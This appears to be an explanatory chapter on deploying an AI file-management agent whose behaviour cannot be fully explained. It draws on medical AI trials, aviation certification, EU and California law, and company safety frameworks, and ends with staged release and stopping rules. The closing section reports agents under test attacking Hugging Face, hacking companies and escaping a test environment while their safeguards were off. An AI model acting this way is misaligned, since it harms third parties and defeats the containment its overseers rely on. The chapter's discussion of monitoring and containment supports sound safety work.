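The storage company has to decide whether to launch its agent with gaps in its safety case, including that nobody can fully explain why the agent acts as it does. Some researchers think the lack of an explanation should rule out any system whose mistakes are serious, while others think good enough test results make an explanation unnecessary. The dispute is older than frontier models, and much of it comes from medicine and criminal justice.

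### Whether to require an explanation

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors are right to use treatments that work, even before anyone knows why they do. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still unsure why it helps. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

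London concluded that accuracy matters more than explanation when nobody understands the underlying causes well, and he called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". But he did not think high accuracy justifies every use. He argued that regulators should limit a system to the specific tasks on which it has been validated, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Before doctors use it, researchers should compare it with current practice in trials that measure outcomes patients care about.

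Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough for people to follow. A separate explanation of a complicated model can't match it everywhere, because people could then use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when.

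An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reason for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists built a simple model of its scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern without using race.

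London assumes that a simpler model is often less accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least for data that come as meaningful quantities such as age or number of arrests. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and she reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict new arrests equally well. The extra factors also create opportunities for error. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, the chance of at least one mistake in a form with 130 entries is

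1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether an equally good interpretable model exists. Rudin accepts that complicated networks have brought large gains in analyzing images, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into them. Nobody has a short list of rules for working out what a customer wants from a request in ordinary language. The storage company can still follow her advice for parts of the product, for example by finding exact duplicates with an ordinary program and using the agent only to process the customer's request.

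Later work gives practical reasons to want explanations. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* notes that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate one they can't understand, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI systems more accurate. Blackman's review finds a convincing case against letting unexplained systems act autonomously in medicine, but not against all unexplained medical AI. The file agent acts on its own, so it is closer to the systems Blackman advises against, unless customers approve its actions.

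### The Swedish mammography trial

A large trial has since provided the kind of evidence London asked for. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system helped detect cancers and gave each mammogram a score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

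| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that screening missed and doctors found later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row shows the main outcome. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial only had to show that AI support did not make this rate more than 20% worse. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, within that limit, so the system passed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) adds that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

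This supports London's argument, because the researchers established the benefit without explaining how the software reads a mammogram. It doesn't refute Rudin's, since the trial did not include an interpretable system for comparison. Radiologists read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial did not test software acting alone. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is detecting cancers that would never have caused harm.

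Several features made the trial decisive, and a frontier agent lacks most of them.

| Feature | Mammography software | File agent | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | Assess a mammogram | Manage files, on requests in any wording | Almost anything a user asks for |
| A fixed system | One version of the software | Possible, if the company freezes the agent | Developers often change the model and its tools |
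| A measurable outcome | Cancer diagnosed after a clear result | A missing file that the customer did not approve | Depends on the task, and some harms are hard to recognise |
| Enough failures to count | One or two per 1,000 women | At most one per million sessions | Some must never happen at all |
| An agreed comparison | Two radiologists | Customers who tidy their own files | Often none |

Each group contained about 53,000 women, so there were about 82 missed cancers with AI support and 93 without it. In 53,000 sessions, a file agent exactly at its limit would make an average of 0.05 unauthorised deletions. A trial of that size could reveal an agent that far exceeds the limit, but it could not confirm that an agent meets it.

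Freezing the system matters even for narrow software. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for the older one. In the trial, that score determined whether a mammogram went to a second radiologist, so an upgrade could change how many mammograms got a second reading. The trial's final results appeared almost five years after the first woman joined, whereas Anthropic moved from Claude Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 between June and November 2026.

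The benefit may also depend on the task having a clear answer. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference well within chance, although the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now far behind the frontier, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. But the trial still shows why the storage company has to test its agent together with the customers who approve its requests, since a customer can ignore a good warning or approve a bad deletion.

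### What aviation requires

Aviation regulators usually want both measured reliability and a traceable design. Engineers estimate how often each dangerous failure will occur, and they link every requirement to the part of the design that meets it and the test that checks it. They assign each component an assurance level based on how much damage its failure could cause, with level A for components whose failure could be catastrophic.

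Machine learning fits this system badly because training finds the parameters, and nobody can trace a requirement to particular ones. In guidance from March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it would initially accept machine learning only in components below the two highest assurance levels, A and B. It set similar limits for air traffic management. It cited limited experience and a lack of accepted methods for meeting some of the strictest objectives. The agency intends to revisit the limits as experience grows.

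For the components it will accept, the guidance requires the applicant to define the conditions in which the component will work, detect inputs outside them, and list the ways it can fail. When a safety assessment needs numbers, the applicant has to give a cautious estimate of the probability of each failure. One method starts from the error on the training data and adds an allowance for the difference between those data and new cases:

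error in use ≈ error in training + generalisation gap.

If the file agent never failed on its training data but the gap could be as large as 0.1%, the company could claim no better than one failure in 1,000 sessions, which is a thousand times its limit. EASA acknowledges that connecting the probabilities used in machine learning with those used in safety analysis is difficult and needs further research.

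The agency also asks for explainability. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes this as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. The amount of explanation should suit the safety risk and the situation. A pilot may need to know within seconds whether to trust a warning, while an investigator has more time and needs more detail. Explainability does not necessarily require a full account of the model's internal computation. EASA also says that tools may not need formal approval if someone independently verifies all their outputs.

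These requirements are not yet general law, but EASA already applies its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions. It published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency still had to answer public comments on the proposal in September. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no human user present.

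Aviation therefore accepts some machine learning without a complete explanation but keeps it out of the components whose failure would do the most damage. The storage company could do the same by letting the agent suggest deletions but giving it no access to the backups.

### What the law requires before release

Rules differ in who bears the burden of proof when the evidence about a product's safety is inconclusive. The developer bears it if the product must then stay off the market, and an authority bears it if the developer can release the product unless the authority shows that it is dangerous. Medicine and aviation mostly put the burden on the developer, while most AI law so far is closer to putting it on the authority.

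| Rule | What the developer must do | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | The developer can release the model, and the European Commission has to act to stop it |
| EU code of practice | Justify in writing that the risks are acceptable | A company that has signed the code should not proceed |
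| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | The developer decides, but has to disclose its assessment |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the provider to test such a model, including adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. The provider does not need a licence, but the Commission can itself evaluate a model and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

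Companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply with these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. A signatory sets its criteria for acceptable risk in advance and adds a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards. It then sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that justification fail. The developer therefore has the burden of proof, although it also chooses the criteria.

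The code also requires companies to say who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without this requirement, a manager could be responsible for stopping a release but be unable to test the model.

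The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It sets no maximum level of risk, so a developer can comply by accurately reporting weak evidence.

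In the autumn of 2026, federal lawmakers were also considering proposals. The effect of inconclusive evidence would depend on the kind of law. Under a licensing law, a developer with inconclusive evidence has to wait. If the government has to persuade a court that a model is dangerous, inconclusive evidence favours release. A law that only requires disclosure, like SB 53, leaves the decision with the developer.

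None of the laws in the table sets a maximum failure rate for the file agent, so the storage company has to choose its own and defend it to its customers. Most of the duties in these laws concern large-scale harms rather than lost photographs, and if the company builds the agent on another firm's model, those duties fall on the other firm.

### What companies promise

Company policies fill part of this gap. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Most of these frameworks were voluntary. They typically list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. For example, Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 allowed general release of a model with such a capability only after a corporate body had judged the safety case adequate. This puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to release the model,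 but the body that reviews its case is part of the same company.

The March 2025 version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could provide. The policy made an exception: Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. It now has to weigh the risk of continuing against the effects of stopping, and outsiders have to rely on its judgment.

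The main argument against one company pausing alone is that competitors may continue, so the world faces much the same danger while the more careful company loses its influence. It is strongest when competitors are close behind. But every company in the race could excuse itself this way by pointing to the others. A promise to pause that depends on what competitors do also gives outsiders little protection when they would need it most.

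In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticise five frameworks, most of them from early 2025. The essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but the views are the authors' own. They object that the frameworks list foreseeable dangers without estimating the total risk, and that none states how much risk would remain after safeguards or how much would be acceptable. They also object that the frameworks treat a model that shows no dangerous capability in tests as if it lacked that capability, although tests can only show the minimum a model is capable of.

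Collman and colleagues illustrate this by adding missing words to the companies' sentences. In Google DeepMind's description of models that "pose risks of severe harm", they insert "we assess to" before "pose". Without those words, the policy does not address a dangerous model that the company wrongly judged safe. Anthropic acknowledged in its framework that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous, but left it out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues object that poor understanding does not justify leaving out a danger and should be recorded in the risk assessment as high uncertainty. They point out that NASA frequently publishes estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure.

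Some of this criticism is now out of date, because Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ways its claims could fail. But the report still calls severe hidden misalignment "very unlikely" without giving a probability. A probability for an unknown danger would be partly a guess, as Collman and colleagues accept. Even a guess can show where a company needs more evidence, though, as the 5% did in the storage company's safety case.

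Developers argue that they can release a model without being sure what it can do if several safeguards protect against harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies took this approach in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, which was more cautious than treating an inconclusive test as a pass. Releasing a model also lets people benefit from it and shows developers failures that their tests missed.

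The argument depends on the safeguards failing for different reasons and on the company being able to repair a failure in time. It is reasonable for harms that are few and reversible. It is much weaker for the kind of harm Collman and colleagues have in mind, which is so large that there would be no chance to try again.

### The cost of waiting

Decision-makers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about risks appears slowly. Policymakers who act too early may commit society to measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave it exposed to serious harm. Developers have a similar problem, because both releasing and withholding a useful system can do harm.

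The mammography trial gives an idea of what patients could lose when deployment is delayed. Sánchez reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. In a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, each year of delay would mean about 140 fewer cancers detected at screening. Some of those cancers might be overdiagnosed, and nobody knew the size of the benefit before the trial. But a regulator who counts only the harm from approving a bad system will overlook the women whose cancers screening misses during the delay.

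A delay of a few weeks costs the storage company's customers much less, mainly some time spent tidying their own files. The company can compare this with what it might learn. Take the earlier 5% chance that the agent has another way to destroy files, which would mean about 1,000 unauthorised deletions a day. If customers typically take 30 days to notice a missing file, the company can expect

0.05 × 1,000 × 30 = 1,500

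lost files before the first complaints bring the problem to light, averaged over both possibilities. If a week of checking would reliably find the other route, waiting is clearly worthwhile.

Waiting is useful only if it produces evidence that could change the decision. Running another million sessions with nearly empty accounts would not help, nor would hoping for a breakthrough in interpretability next month. The company should decide what evidence it is waiting for, how long it will take to get, and which result would allow the launch.

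### Choices short of full release

The company can also launch in ways that need less evidence.

| Choice | For the file agent | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions | The agent can move files to a recoverable bin but not delete them | Proof or tests that it has no other way to destroy a file | It finds another way, or the bin empties before the customer notices |
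| Checkable tasks | The agent removes only exact duplicates | A simple program that checks every request | The company gradually adds tasks that the program can't check |
| Staged release | 10,000 sessions a day at first | Reason to think early customers resemble later ones | The dangerous condition first appears at a later stage |
| Monitoring with a stopping rule | The company pauses the agent after a set number of unauthorised deletions | A fast, accurate count and a tested way to stop | Reports arrive late, or managers ignore the rule |
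| Withholding | Customers keep the present product | Reason to think the risk outweighs the benefit | A competitor launches something worse, or staff use the agent anyway |

These choices are most useful in combination. Suppose the agent's failure rate is *p*, customers run *n* sessions a day, and the company takes *t* days to detect a problem and stop. The expected number of failures before it stops is

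*p* × *n* × *t*.

If *p* is one in 1,000 and *t* is 30 days, a full launch with a million sessions a day leads to 30,000 unauthorised deletions. A first stage with 10,000 sessions a day leads to 300. If the agent can only move files to a bin that keeps them for 90 days, customers can recover all 300. The bin has to keep files for much longer than customers take to notice a loss, so the company needs to measure how long customers take.

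The company should choose the first customers at random, because volunteers may differ from other customers. The company's test accounts were nearly empty. If half of all sessions involve full accounts, a random sample of 10,000 sessions will include about 5,000 with full accounts, so the first day could reveal a fault that no earlier test could have found. Even a random sample provides little evidence about failures that depend on a future date, a new tool or many more agents working at once.

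The company also needs to calculate the threshold for a stopping rule. Suppose it has reached a million sessions a day and the agent is exactly at its limit, averaging one unauthorised deletion a day. If failures are independent, the agent will sometimes make two or three in a day by chance. A rule that stops it after five deletions in one day would have about a 28% chance of stopping it unnecessarily within three months. Raising the threshold to six reduces that chance to about 5%.

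With a threshold of six, the company has a 93% chance of stopping an agent on the first day after its failure rate rises to ten times the limit. If the rate only doubles, the rule will take about 60 days on average to trigger. The company therefore also needs a threshold for the monthly total, which would rise from about 30 to about 60 if the rate doubled. It should write down both thresholds before the launch, when no one is under pressure yet to explain away a bad result.

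The count has to come from something more reliable than complaints. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and routine use had not revealed how poorly it performed. The storage company could contact a random sample of customers after each session and ask whether anything is missing.

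People's ability to supervise a system may also decline as they come to rely on it. In a study that Sánchez cites, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before it became routine in their work, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that AI caused the drop, but the company shouldn't assume that customers will read the agent's requests as carefully in the third month as in the first week. It can check whether they do by occasionally including harmless test requests that a careful customer would reject.

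On the evidence so far, the company would have good reason to start with exact duplicates, the recoverable bin and 10,000 sessions a day. It could then add customers and tasks one at a time, so that if failures rose, it would know which change to reverse. It would not yet have good reason to let the agent delete files permanently, because that would require evidence of a failure rate of one in a million, which it still lacks.

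This approach works because the company can withdraw the agent and customers can restore their files. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't recall the copies, so a stopping rule is useless after release. A stopping rule also can't take back instructions for a weapon once a model has given them to someone. In both cases the developer has to get its evidence before release or withhold the model.

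### Internal use is also deployment

A developer that withholds a model from customers may still let its own staff and agents use it, so the model can cause harm before the developer decides whether to release it. For example, the attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was still testing.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, warns in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) that models inside AI companies often run with fewer safeguards than the public versions. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said its Claude models hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions. Evaluators sometimes need to remove safeguards to measure what the model itself can do. But the model then has its full abilities and the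 fewest barriers, so the test environment has to contain it.

Chan also said that the evaluations companies publish may not reflect how they had used the models. An assessor should therefore ask when internal use began, what permissions the model had and which safeguards were switched off. Some rules already cover the period before release. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU code of practice applies its test of acceptable risk to development and use as well as release.

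A stopping rule can apply to internal use too. Gioino reports that in September OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training for the second time in three months. A pause after an escape limits further damage but doesn't help anyone the model has already harmed.

The storage company's engineers might want to try the agent on their own servers for a few weeks before customers get it. An engineer's account may have access to every customer's files and the backups, while a customer's session has access to only one account. An internal trial with the engineer's permissions could therefore destroy more files than the public launch. The company should set up the restricted permissions, the recoverable bin and the stopping rule before its own staff run their first session.
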